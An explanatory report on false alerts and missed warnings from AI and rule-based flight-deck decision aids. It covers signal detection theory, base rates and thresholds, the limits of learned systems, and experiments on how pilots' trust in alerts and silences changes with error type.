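# False Alerts and Missed Warnings from AI Decision Support on the Flight Deck, and How Pilots Can Question Them

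## What are false positives and false negatives on a flight deck, and where is AI used there?

Aircraft carry systems that warn pilots of dangers such as rising ground or another aircraft, and some newer systems recommend a course of action, such as which airport to divert to. Both are decision aids, which inform, warn or advise the crew but leave the decision to them. A false positive, or false alert, is a report of a danger or fault that does not exist. A false negative, or missed warning, is the absence of a warning when the danger is real. Both errors have occurred for as long as cockpits have had warning systems, and most of the research on them concerns systems whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now starting to be used for the same purpose, mostly in the form of machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules.

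### One detector, four outcomes

The Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne developed PilotEye, a traffic detector for light aircraft. A camera films the air ahead, and a neural network, a program tuned on example images, picks out objects that could be a hazard and alerts the pilot. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes the kind of encounter the system is designed for. A light aircraft at 3,000 feet is approaching scattered cloud while a glider descends across its path. The glider has neither ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts an aircraft's position, nor FLARM, a collision alarm common in gliders, so it doesn't appear on the pilot's traffic display. The pilot hasn't seen it either, but PilotEye detects it early enough for an unhurried turn.

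Collisions of this kind are rare but happen regularly. *Sunny Swift* (2026), a bulletin from the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), reports an average of six fatal mid-air collisions a year, with 13 deaths, in general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying) across the member states of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

At any moment of such a flight, there either is or is not a conflicting aircraft ahead, and the system either alerts or does not.

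| | The system alerts | The system is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A glider is on a collision course** | True alert | Missed warning (false negative) |
| **Nothing is in the way** | False alert (false positive) | Correct silence |

A false alert sounds the same as a true one, and a missed warning leaves the flight deck as quiet as it would be with no hazard. The pilot knows whether an alert has sounded, which gives the column of the table, but has to work out whether there is a hazard, which gives the row.

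PilotEye could make either kind of error. It would give a false alert if its network classified a scrap of cloud as a parachute. Misses have more causes. AOPA reports that performance falls as visibility gets worse, though the system tolerates some dirt and fog on the lens. The forward camera covers 60 degrees, according to Aerospace Testing International, so traffic overtaking from behind is out of its view. Hughes, in the same magazine, gives a detection distance of two miles for a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, and a few hundred yards for a small drone. Two light aircraft meeting head-on at 120 knots each would cover the two miles in about 26 seconds. One of them would reach a hovering drone 300 yards ahead in roughly four seconds, so an alert at that distance would be little more useful than none.

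The alert threshold is the strength of evidence at which the system warns. Raising it reduces false alerts but increases missed warnings, and lowering it does the opposite. The share of alerts that are true also depends heavily on how rare real conflicts are.

A nuisance alert is correct by the system's own rules but of no use to the crew in that situation. For example, PilotEye might announce an aircraft that the pilot is following round the circuit to land and can already see clearly. Better sensing or classification can fix false alerts but not nuisance alerts, which need a better rule for when to alert the crew.

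### The crew and the warnings it already has

On an airliner, two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks that path, the systems and the other pilot, calls out anything that departs from the plan, and usually handles the radio and checklists. The captain and first officer swap these roles from flight to flight, but the captain remains in command. When an alert sounds, the pilot flying must control the aircraft and perhaps fly an escape manoeuvre, so the pilot monitoring is often better placed to look for evidence that the alert is right or wrong. In most light aircraft, one person does both jobs.

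This report refers often to two warning systems. The first is the terrain awareness and warning system, or TAWS (EGPWS is a common make), which warns pilots of approaching ground. It compares the aircraft's position, height and track with a stored map of terrain and projects the path ahead. If it detects a danger, it sounds a caution and then, if the danger persists, a command to pull up. Other rules use the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, to detect dangers such as a fast descent close to the surface. An obstacle missing from the map can cause a missed warning, and an error in the aircraft's computed position can cause either a missed warning or a false alert.

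The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their range and relative height from the replies, and estimates the time until their closest approach. When that time falls below a set limit, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic". If the conflict continues, the version that airliners carry commands a climb or a descent. If both aircraft have this version, the two units coordinate so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, which is one reason to put a camera on a light aircraft. TCAS also produces a well-known nuisance alert when an aircraft climbs fast towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. The system projects the climb past that altitude and commands the crew to stop climbing, although they were about to level off.

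### Alerts and advice

A flight deck system can state a fact ("Traffic"), give an instruction ("Climb") or make a recommendation ("divert to X") that rests on a long chain of facts and judgements. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is building a system that makes such recommendations, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS). *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes its design. IPAS collects data from the aircraft and its surroundings. When it recognises a technical malfunction, it first shows the crew how the fault affects the flight and what they now need from an alternate airport. It then lists airports, each with an overall rating and six coloured icons for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Pilots can open an airport's page to see the individual values behind its rating.

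The layout supports FORDEC, a routine pilots have used since the 1990s to make decisions under pressure: establish the facts, list the options, weigh risks and benefits, decide, execute, and check. IPAS carries out much of the first three steps for the pilots.

When a system gives advice, a wrong answer corresponds to a false alert and a missing answer to a missed warning. IPAS would give a wrong answer if it put an airport at the top of its list when the runway there was too short for the damaged aircraft. An answer would be missing if IPAS left the best airport off the list, or gave no prompt while fog closed in on the destination. Ternus extended the system to normal flights, with a function that monitors conditions along the route and at the destination, so pilots may now take the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing has changed.

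A single recommendation can contain both a false positive and a false negative, since ranking a bad airport first often pushes a good one down. There may also be no clear fact to check the advice against. Whether a glider is present is a matter of fact, but two competent captains can disagree about which of two airports is better, so some of an adviser's "errors" are differences of judgement.

All these systems are supposed to improve the crew's situational awareness. In an influential 1995 account, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the glider case, the pilot has to notice the glider, then grasp that it is at the same height and crossing, then foresee that the two paths will meet. PilotEye helps with noticing and leaves most of the rest to the pilot.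 DLR's diagram of IPAS shows the system handling perception, comprehension and projection. A system that handles all three offers more help, but its mistakes are harder to check, because a pilot who can look out of the window for a glider can't do the same for the next hour's weather at an airport 200 miles away.

### How a learned system differs from a rule-based one

TAWS and TCAS run on rules that people wrote, such as sounding an alert when the time to closest approach drops below a limit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators like this approach because engineers can trace each function back to a written requirement and test whether the code meets it. A machine learning model instead extracts statistical patterns from a large body of training data, so a regulator has to judge the data and the training as well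 as the software.

Nobody could write rules for how every glider looks against every cloud, so Daedalean trained its network on video from flights over different regions. Bas Gouverneur, the company's chief executive, told AOPA that the trained network has no lines of code that anyone could check against requirements. It has millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace how they affect a given output.

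Daedalean fixes the network before installation, so it does not learn in flight and the same input always gives the same output. If the network gets an image wrong, it will make the same mistake whenever it receives that image, but nobody can list in advance which images it will get wrong. AOPA therefore goes too far in concluding from the fixed design that the system is "always predictable".

In *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI, several of whom worried that flight data come overwhelmingly from normal operations. A system trained on them may have had no example of the rare emergency in which the crew most needs help. Large networks can memorise unusual cases if the training data include them, contrary to one interviewee's view that machine learning absorbs all special cases into the general rule.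 Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that developers design the newer AI-assisted systems to handle a wider range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation can. This can be true even if the experts' worry is justified, because a good learned detector should cope with a glider at an angle that no programmer thought of, but may still fail on an object unlike anything in its training set.

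### What exists in late 2026

The trade publication Aviation International News (AIN, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Daedalean was seeking approval from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its visual traffic detection system, PilotEye, and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. The regulators had finished two of four audits, and AIN expected certification by the end of 2025. Earlier target dates had slipped, including 2023 in a Daedalean roadmap and early 2025 in Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. In an interview with Scerri for *Vertical* magazine, Gouverneur described a test flight in which a Bell OH-58 helicopter flew a 70-nautical-mile circuit with the traffic detection running. Destinus (2026), a maker of unmanned aircraft, announced in January 2026 that it had bought Daedalean and that work on civil pilot assistance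 would continue.

Diversion advisers are at the research stage. DLR calls IPAS a research platform and has tested it with pilots in simulators, including 18 in an Airbus A320 simulator for Ternus's study. FOR-DEC AI, a demonstration system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, has a similar purpose. It organises operational information, compares options and points out uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) lists it among ten finalists, out of 50 entries, in a competition that EASA held in Cologne in September, but being a finalist does not show that any airline uses it.

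Manual-search assistants take a question in ordinary language and return the relevant passage or a summary of it. Suppliers of electronic manuals already sell them to airlines, so they count as in service, but they run on tablets and office computers rather than the aircraft's certified equipment. It is unclear how much crews use them in flight. An assistant might wrongly return a procedure for a different variant of the aircraft, or fail to find a limitation that applies.

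AI also suggests routes to dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights. Alaska Airlines adopted a program called Flyways in 2021. It proposes route changes to avoid weather or congestion, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects them. The pilots receive the outcome as a flight plan or a message, so they can easily forget that an algorithm helped produce it.

Merlin Pilot, which is still being tested, does much more than advise pilots. On a Cessna Caravan flight with a CNN reporter aboard, the system listened to a mock air traffic controller, replied by radio, and turned the aircraft after the test pilot said "Authorize". Its maker, Merlin Labs, reports hundreds of test flights and is seeking FAA certification.

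No machine-learned system seems to have been certified for a safety-critical job in the cockpit. AOPA stated in autumn 2025 that no such certified system existed in civil aviation. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics still treated the move into safety-critical roles as an unsolved problem. EASA's paper on its AI work for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) names no approved product. A system may have been certified very recently.

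The runway-overrun alerting system that EASA approved for Embraer's E2 airliner may not use AI, though its approval could easily be mistaken for the first of an AI system. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the earliest AI approvals to come in runway-overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may not stop before the runway ends. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) then reported the E2 approval in July. The article credits the system with "predictive algorithms", which could describe an ordinary landing-distance calculation as well as a trained model.

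EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. Aviation engineers grade equipment by development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA said it would at first accept learned components only at level C or below. Daedalean is submitting PilotEye at level C, the highest level EASA currently accepts for a learned system.

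### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much the human hands over to them. Its 2024 paper had three levels, and its 2026 account adds a Level 0 below them. The Level 2 examples below come from EASA, and the others are illustrations that fit its definitions.

| Level | Division of work | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software gathers or analyses information in the background; the crew does not interact with it and no decision depends on it | A model that sorts recorded engine data during flight |
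| 1 | Software supports the crew's perception (1A) or choice (1B); the crew decides and carries out every action | PilotEye (1A); the IPAS list of airports (1B) |
| 2 | Software can select and carry out actions; the crew oversees them and can override any of them | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for the approach (2A); a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human one (2B) |
| 3 | Software has full authority, under remote supervision (3A) or none (3B) | A system that takes over and lands after the pilot loses consciousness |

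Merlin Pilot, as CNN describes it, fits Level 2 because the system made the turn after a human gave the go-ahead. The other flight-deck systems in the survey belong to Level 1, where a false alert is only a sound or a symbol until a pilot acts on it. At Level 2, the aircraft may already be turning when the crew begins to doubt the reason for the turn. EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover both levels. Level 3 has so far only been addressed in a draft concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June.

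## Why do warning systems err, and why are most alerts to rare dangers false?

A warning system infers danger from signs that tend to accompany it, such as how fast another aircraft is closing in, judging by its transponder replies, or how closely a patch of an image resembles a glider. Harmless situations sometimes produce strong signs of danger and dangerous ones produce weak signs, so a system that must either sound an alert or stay silent will give some false alerts and miss some real dangers. Signal detection theory describes how many of each error to expect. Engineers developed it for radar in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. It applies to both hand-written rules and neural networks.

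### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a traffic detector reduces each short interval of flight to one number, x, which is higher when the evidence of a conflicting aircraft is stronger. The values of x from many intervals without a conflict form a bell curve. Those from intervals with a conflict form another bell curve, further to the right, and the two overlap. The simplest version of the theory assumes normal curves of equal width and measures x in standard deviations from the centre of the no-conflict curve. The distance between the two centres is then the detector's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the detector is useless. The curves overlap less as d′ increases.

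The alert threshold is a point t on the same scale, and the system warns whenever x exceeds it. The hit rate H is the share of the danger curve to the right of t, and the false-alert rate F is the share of the no-danger curve to the right of t:

H = Φ(d′ − t)

F = Φ(−t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and the miss rate is 1 − H. Moving t to the right lowers both H and F, and moving it to the left raises both, so while the curves overlap, no shift of t reduces misses and false alerts at once. Applying z, the inverse of Φ, to both equations and subtracting one from the other gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). The threshold t cancels, so d′ measures the quality of the evidence regardless of how cautiously the designer has set the alert.

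In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic display with a deliberately imperfect alert. At one setting, the alert caught 78% of conflicts and also sounded for 29% of harmless encounters. At a lower threshold, tested with a new group of pilots, it caught 91% of conflicts and sounded for 47% of harmless encounters, though its sensitivity (d′) had hardly changed. They also tested an alert with a middle level for doubtful cases, which amounts to two thresholds on one detector. This alert caught 64% of conflicts with a 19% false-alert rate if only the top level counts as a warning, and 85% with a 50% false-alert rate if both levels count.

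To reduce both errors, a designer has to increase d′ with better evidence, for instance from a second sensor, a more accurate terrain map or a better-trained network.

### Why rare dangers make most alerts false

The hit rate gives the chance of an alert when there is danger. A pilot who has just heard an alert needs the reverse, the chance of danger given the alert, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). The counterpart for silence is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent intervals that really are safe. Both depend on the base rate p, the share of all intervals in which danger is present, and both follow from Bayes' theorem:

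PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

The table shows how a hypothetical detector would perform over ten million intervals if danger were present in 1 interval out of 10,000. At the first setting, the detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alert rate, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4.65. At the second, the threshold is high enough to cut the false-alert rate to 1 in 10,000.

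| | Lower threshold (t = 2.33) | Higher threshold (t = 3.72) |
|---|---|---|
| False-alert rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hit rate | 99% | 82.5% |
| Dangers that trigger an alert, out of 1,000 | 990 | 825 |
| Missed dangers | 10 | 175 |
| False alerts | 99,990 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true (PPV) | about 1% | about 45% |
| Silent intervals that hide a danger | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 57,000 |

At the lower threshold, only about 1 alert in 100 is true, even though the detector is right 99% of the time whether or not there is danger. There are 9,999 safe intervals for every dangerous one, so even a 1% false-alert rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising the threshold makes nearly half of the alerts true, but the detector then misses about 17.5% of dangers instead of 1%. Combining the 99% hit rate with the higher threshold's false-alert rate would require a better detector,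 with a d′ of about 6.

The negative predictive value is above 99.99% in both columns, but danger is so rare that a system that never gave a warning would also score 99.99%.

Laboratory figures can be misleading for the same reason. Wickens and Colcombe report that about 70% of alerts were true at their lower threshold, but more than half of the encounters in their experiment were conflicts. If only 1 encounter in 10,000 were a conflict, only about 1 in 5,000 of the same alerts would be true. Wickens and Colcombe caution that real airspace has far fewer conflicts than their experiment, and that the share of true alerts may fall well below half for very rare events.

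When danger is common, moving the threshold changes the reliability of alerts and all-clears by more similar amounts. For *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler built several cueing systems for a task in which half of the images contained a target. Two of the systems had the same d′ of 1.93 but different thresholds. With the high threshold, 90% of alerts and 75% of all-clears were correct. With the low threshold, 75% of alerts and 90% of all-clears were correct. In the rare-danger example, raising the threshold increases the positive predictive value from 1% to 45% but barely changes the negative predictive value.

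Serious dangers in airline flying are much rarer than 1 interval in 10,000, which would mean one every 167 flying hours if an interval lasts one minute. At a base rate of 1 in ten million, only about 1 in 1,200 alerts would be true, even with the higher threshold. But a system with a low positive predictive value can still alert rarely. With one-minute intervals, the lower threshold gives a false alert about every 100 minutes and the higher one about every 167 hours. A pilot using a good system could go years between alerts and never hear a true one.

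### Where should the designer set the threshold?

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. Let C_M be the cost of a miss compared with a correct warning, and C_F the cost of a false alert compared with correct silence. If the evidence makes the probability of danger q, the expected cost of warning is (1 − q)C_F and the expected cost of silence is qC_M. The system should warn when silence would cost more, and Bayes' theorem turns that condition into a rule about the evidence. Warn when x is at least β* times as likely under danger as under no danger, where

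β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_F / C_M]

For two normal curves of equal width, the threshold that satisfies this rule is

t* = d′/2 + (ln β*) / d′

The best alert threshold is higher when the danger is rare and lower when a miss does much more harm than a false alert. In the worked example, the lower threshold is the best choice if a miss is about 10,000 times as harmful as a false alert, and the higher one if it is about 15 times as harmful. The larger ratio is easy to defend when a miss means a collision and a false alert means a glance out of the window, but harder to defend when a false alert leads to a violent escape manoeuvre near other traffic. In either case, a system that gives mostly false alerts may still have the right threshold.

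The formula's main weakness here is that it treats the harm from a false alert as fixed. Frequent false alerts can make crews slower to act on the next alert, so each one makes later warnings less useful. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume misses do more harm, and do not always realise that false alerts can lead people to ignore the system. The formula is also hard to apply because it depends on the far tails of the two curves, where the evidence may not follow a normal distribution and test data are scarce.

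### Why looking further ahead makes prediction less certain

A system that predicts a conflict has to project the paths of both aircraft, and small errors grow with time. Suppose an airliner at 480 knots is flying a track one degree away from the one the system assumes. It will be about 0.14 nautical miles to the side of its predicted position after one minute and about 2.8 miles after 20 minutes. The second error is nearly as large as the 3-mile radius used to define a conflict in the student pilots' experiment. In that time, the wind may also change, or a controller may turn one of the aircraft.

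In the theory's terms, the centres of the two curves stay the same distance apart while both curves spread out, so d′ falls. If the spread doubles, the d′ of the detector in the worked example drops from 4.65 to 2.33. If its false-alert rate were kept at 1%, it would catch half of the dangers instead of 99%.

TCAS avoids much of this uncertainty by waiting until less than a minute before the closest approach to alert the crew. A display for planning a route around traffic has to warn earlier, so Wickens and Colcombe expect it to be considerably less reliable. Waiting makes the alert more accurate but leaves the crew less time to act on it. The problem is harder for an adviser such as IPAS, because the weather at an airport an hour away can change in ways that current measurements can't reveal.

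### The trade-off in aircraft maintenance

Airlines already face this trade-off in predictive maintenance, where software searches flight data for signs that a part is about to fail. The alerts go to engineers on the ground, who usually have hours or days to check them. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) reports that repair firms are changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

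Three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describe how to manage a catalogue of thousands of such alerts in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025). They recommend that a team set a minimum performance for each alert, based on the costs involved, before writing it. After release, the team compares the number of alerts per flight with the number it expected, to see whether the threshold is producing too many or too few. Precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (the hit rate) are harder to measure because they require records of which parts mechanics removed and what they found. The engineers therefore suggest ranking alerts by how often airlines act on them, and calculating precision and recall only for the worst. This ranking is practical, but it measures acceptance, so a true alert that airlines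 ignore will rank poorly.

Sindewald and colleagues give an example from the Boeing 737 MAX that shows what happens when the base rate changes. A valve regulates the temperature of air taken from the engine, and its main fault was a tear in a seal. Boeing wrote an alert that detected the tear early. The supplier then modified the valve so that the seal rarely tore, and Boeing is now suppressing the alert on modified aircraft. If Boeing left it running there, the alert would work as well as before, but most alerts would be false because so few seals would be torn. Sindewald and colleagues warn that failing to retire old alerts leads to fatigue and distrust among the people who receive them.

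### Errors particular to learned systems

This applies to both learned and hand-written systems, but with a learned system it is harder to know where the two curves lie, and they can move when conditions change. EASA lists unrepresentative data and unintended behaviour among the main challenges that machine learning brings to aviation.

The clearest evidence concerns inputs unlike the training data. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study from Airbus and French research institutes, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find runways using 1,000 real daytime images. They tested it on airports that were not in the training data and scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the runways, placing them accurately and marking nothing else. The network scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. In one typical night image, it missed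 the runway entirely. Adding simulated images to the training data, half of them night scenes, raised the night score to as much as 43.8, still well below the same network's daytime score of 67.5.

More varied training data do not always help as much. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) tested models that label the contents of drone images and scored them on how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones. Models trained on simulated clear weather scored 48.7% on real daytime images, 21.3% at night and 12.9% in fog. Training on a mixture of conditions raised the fog score to 38.4% but the night score only to 23.4%. Designers can at least foresee night and fog and test for them, but they might not think of an unusual combination of glare, snow and runway markings.

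Learned systems also fail on inputs that look familiar. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that a network may have learned to rely on a coincidental feature of its training images, such as haze or colour tone, instead of the shape of the runway. Good test results do not rule this out if the test images share that feature. They argue that such a network could fail in conditions it was designed for, even when several separately trained networks agree on the answer.

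Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how hard such failures are to catch. Their runway detector made an error on about 20% of 2,212 simulated test images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. They added one monitor that checked whether the aircraft was in the expected position for landing and another that compared image properties, such as brightness, with the training data. About 63% of the faulty images passed both checks. With a third monitor, which looked for unusual activity inside the network, the system caught 48% of the faulty images but also rejected 39% of the sound ones, so it did little better than rejecting images at random. These were simple monitors chosen to illustrate a method, and some of the sound images lay outside the detector's intended conditions. But a monitor is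 itself a detector with a threshold. When the researchers added mild noise, the monitor that checked image properties caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of the images.

The learned detector in the same study gives each object it finds a confidence score and reports only objects that score above an alert threshold. Dario and colleagues set the threshold at 0.695 to balance false detections against missed runways, without weighing the consequences of each error in flight. At that setting 87% of detections were correct, but every test image contained a runway. On images with no runway, any detection would be false, so a smaller share of detections would be correct if the system ran throughout the flight.

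A confidence score is also easy to mistake for a probability. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. If all the scores are simply too high, the designer can correct them, and d′ does not change. When wrong answers score as high as right ones, the curves overlap more and no cut-off can separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Even an accurate score can mislead if danger was more common in training than in flight. Suppose half of a network's training examples showed a danger, and it now gives a 99% probability of one. If the base rate in flight is 1 in 10,000, the true probability is about 1%.

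Errors can also repeat across a fleet. If every aircraft carries the same network, they all share its weakness at night or on one unusual runway, so a second aircraft can't provide an independent check. A mistake in a shared terrain map also affects every aircraft that uses it, but engineers can find and correct it. Safran monitored more than 600,000 flights at ten airlines while developing its FleetLife maintenance service, according to Military Aerospace's *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft*. At that scale, a false alert on 1 flight in 10,000 would mean 60 false alerts, and if they had a common cause, most might fall on one route or in one season. Sindewald and colleagues add that learned maintenance alerts drift as conditions change, so operators have to keep measuring them after release.

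Language models, which generate text, can invent facts or leave them out. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) cites research in which models specially trained for a technical field invented information, including regulations and aircraft limits, in 15–25% of their answers to technical questions. An invented limit could make a crew reject a safe runway. The 15–25% figure comes from earlier models, and newer ones may do better.

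Developers try to reduce invented answers by having the model search approved documents before it answers. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a pilot adviser of this kind, which its developers connected to a flight simulator and showed to professional pilots. If the search misses the relevant page, the answer may still read just as smoothly. Developers can also make the model decline to answer when the documents give weak support. This is a threshold too, and raising it reduces invented answers but leaves more questions unanswered.

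## How do false alerts and missed warnings change pilots' behaviour?

As pilots use a warning system, they learn how far they can depend on it, and this affects how they act both when it sounds and when it is silent. In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting as if there is danger when the system warns, from reliance, which means acting as if all is well when it is silent. A pilot who complies with a traffic alert stops other work to look for the aircraft, or follows the command to climb. A pilot who relies on the same system searches the sky less while it is quiet, and has more time for navigation and the radio.

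Meyer predicted that compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (trusting silence) should each depend on only one kind of error. Wiczorek and colleagues, including Meyer, explained why. Once an alert sounds, only the proportion of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value) matters, and false alerts reduce it. During silence, only how often silence is safe matters, and misses reduce that. A sensible pilot whose system often gives false alerts should therefore be slower to believe an alert but no more watchful in quiet periods. If the system often misses dangers, the pilot should be more watchful in quiet periods but still act at once on an alert. A designer who lowers the alert threshold would then lose some compliance and gain some reliance, and could weigh the two against each other.

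Researchers have studied how false alerts and missed warnings affect behaviour mostly with scripted aids that made errors at a set rate. Only one of the pilot experiments below used an aid that imitated a machine-learned system.

### Misses make people watch more

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction with errors frequent enough to show clear effects. They asked 32 students to hold a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, a rough stand-in for flying by hand, while monitoring a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to combine two indicators into one number and check whether it fell within a range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. If it did not, the system had failed and they had to press a key. Each participant completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

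One group worked unaided, and the other three had a synthetic voice that announced failures. For one of these three groups, the voice was always right. For another, it announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alerts, so 56% of its alerts were true and nothing had failed whenever it was silent. For the last, it gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so all its alerts were true but nothing had failed in only 56% of the cases when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

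| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alerts | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alerts | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with silence when the aid missed a failure | – | – | – | 5% |
| Response time on trials with a true alert | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

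The results for misses fit the prediction. Participants with the miss-prone aid accepted every alert and responded as fast as those with the perfect aid, so their compliance did not fall. Their reliance did fall, and they found 95% of the missed failures themselves. Their extra vigilance also led them to report a failure on 18% of the trials in which the aid was correctly silent.

Eye-tracking shows where the extra attention came from. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone to a series of targets. On the way, the pilots searched a camera view for other objects on the ground and monitored gauges for system failures. There were ten failures in all. Again, one group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid gave three false alerts and missed one failure,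 while a fourth group's gave one false alert and missed three failures.

In quiet periods, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for unaided pilots and 5.7% for pilots with the perfect aid, even though the miss-prone aid caught seven failures in ten. They spent less time on the camera view and found 61% of the objects there, compared with 82% for pilots with the perfect aid and 89% for unaided pilots. The difference in objects found was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. When an alert sounded during a busy period, they looked at the gauges within 4.0 seconds on average, about as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid (4.5 seconds).

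### False alerts affect responses to silence too

False alerts lowered compliance, as Meyer predicted. In the gauge experiment, participants whose aid gave false alerts still accepted 93% of the true ones, but took about four times as long as those with the perfect aid. The delay suggests that they checked the gauge before responding, yet they still accepted about a third of the false alerts. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than participants with no aid, even though their aid alerted them to every failure. Participants whose aid missed some failures were not reliably better or worse at this than the unaided group.

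The cry-wolf effect is a late or missing response to a true alert after a history of false ones. It was much larger in the drone experiment, but only when the pilots were busy. In busy periods, pilots whose aid was prone to false alerts took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, nearly as long as unaided pilots took after a failure (19 seconds). They then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group before responding. They detected only 42% of the failures, compared with 58% for the miss-prone group and 92% for the unaided group. In quiet periods, every group detected every failure, and all three aided groups were faster than the unaided one.

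PilotEye's two-mile range gives about 26 seconds' notice of another light aircraft approaching head-on, so a 16-second delay would leave a pilot ten seconds to find it and turn. The drone pilots became this slow after very few false alerts, but Wickens and colleagues had told them to expect more, so the briefing probably caused some of their distrust.

Meyer's prediction fails on reliance. Participants in the gauge experiment whose aid gave false alerts had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent, because it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert, when a participant who relied on the aid could concentrate on the joystick. The error was 243 with the aid prone to false alerts and 182 with the miss-prone aid, a difference that could be chance. They report 98 without an aid and 131 with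 the perfect aid, but describe the perfect aid as an improvement, so they probably swapped the two figures. Either way, the group with false alerts tracked worse than both of these groups. In the eye-tracking data, drone pilots with the aid prone to false alerts looked at the gauges for 11.3% of quiet time, about twice as long as those with the perfect aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this. Frequent alerts may be disruptive in themselves, and false alerts may reduce trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. Participants may also have read the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. The aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so reading early would have been sensible even for participants who trusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues object that reading the gauge early should have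 made participants respond faster to alerts, but they responded more slowly.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on false alerts being easier to notice. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". Feedback after every trial made misses as obvious as false alerts, and every aid made both kinds of error. They measured each participant's own threshold for reporting a target,

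c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where H and F are now the participant's own hit and false-alert rates, and z is as before. A higher c means more reluctance to report a target. They then defined

compliance = c(no cue) − c(red cue)

reliance = c(green cue) − c(no cue)

so that zero means the cue made no difference. Compliance stayed the same whether 75% or 95% of green cues were correct. Reliance did depend on the red cues. When 95% of red cues were correct, participants relied on the green ones. When only 75% of red cues were correct, they did not rely on the green ones at all, although 90% of those were correct in both conditions. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), the journal version of the work, reports that the irrelevant error rate had no significant effect on participants' subjective estimates. They may therefore have known that the green cues were good and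 still not acted on them.

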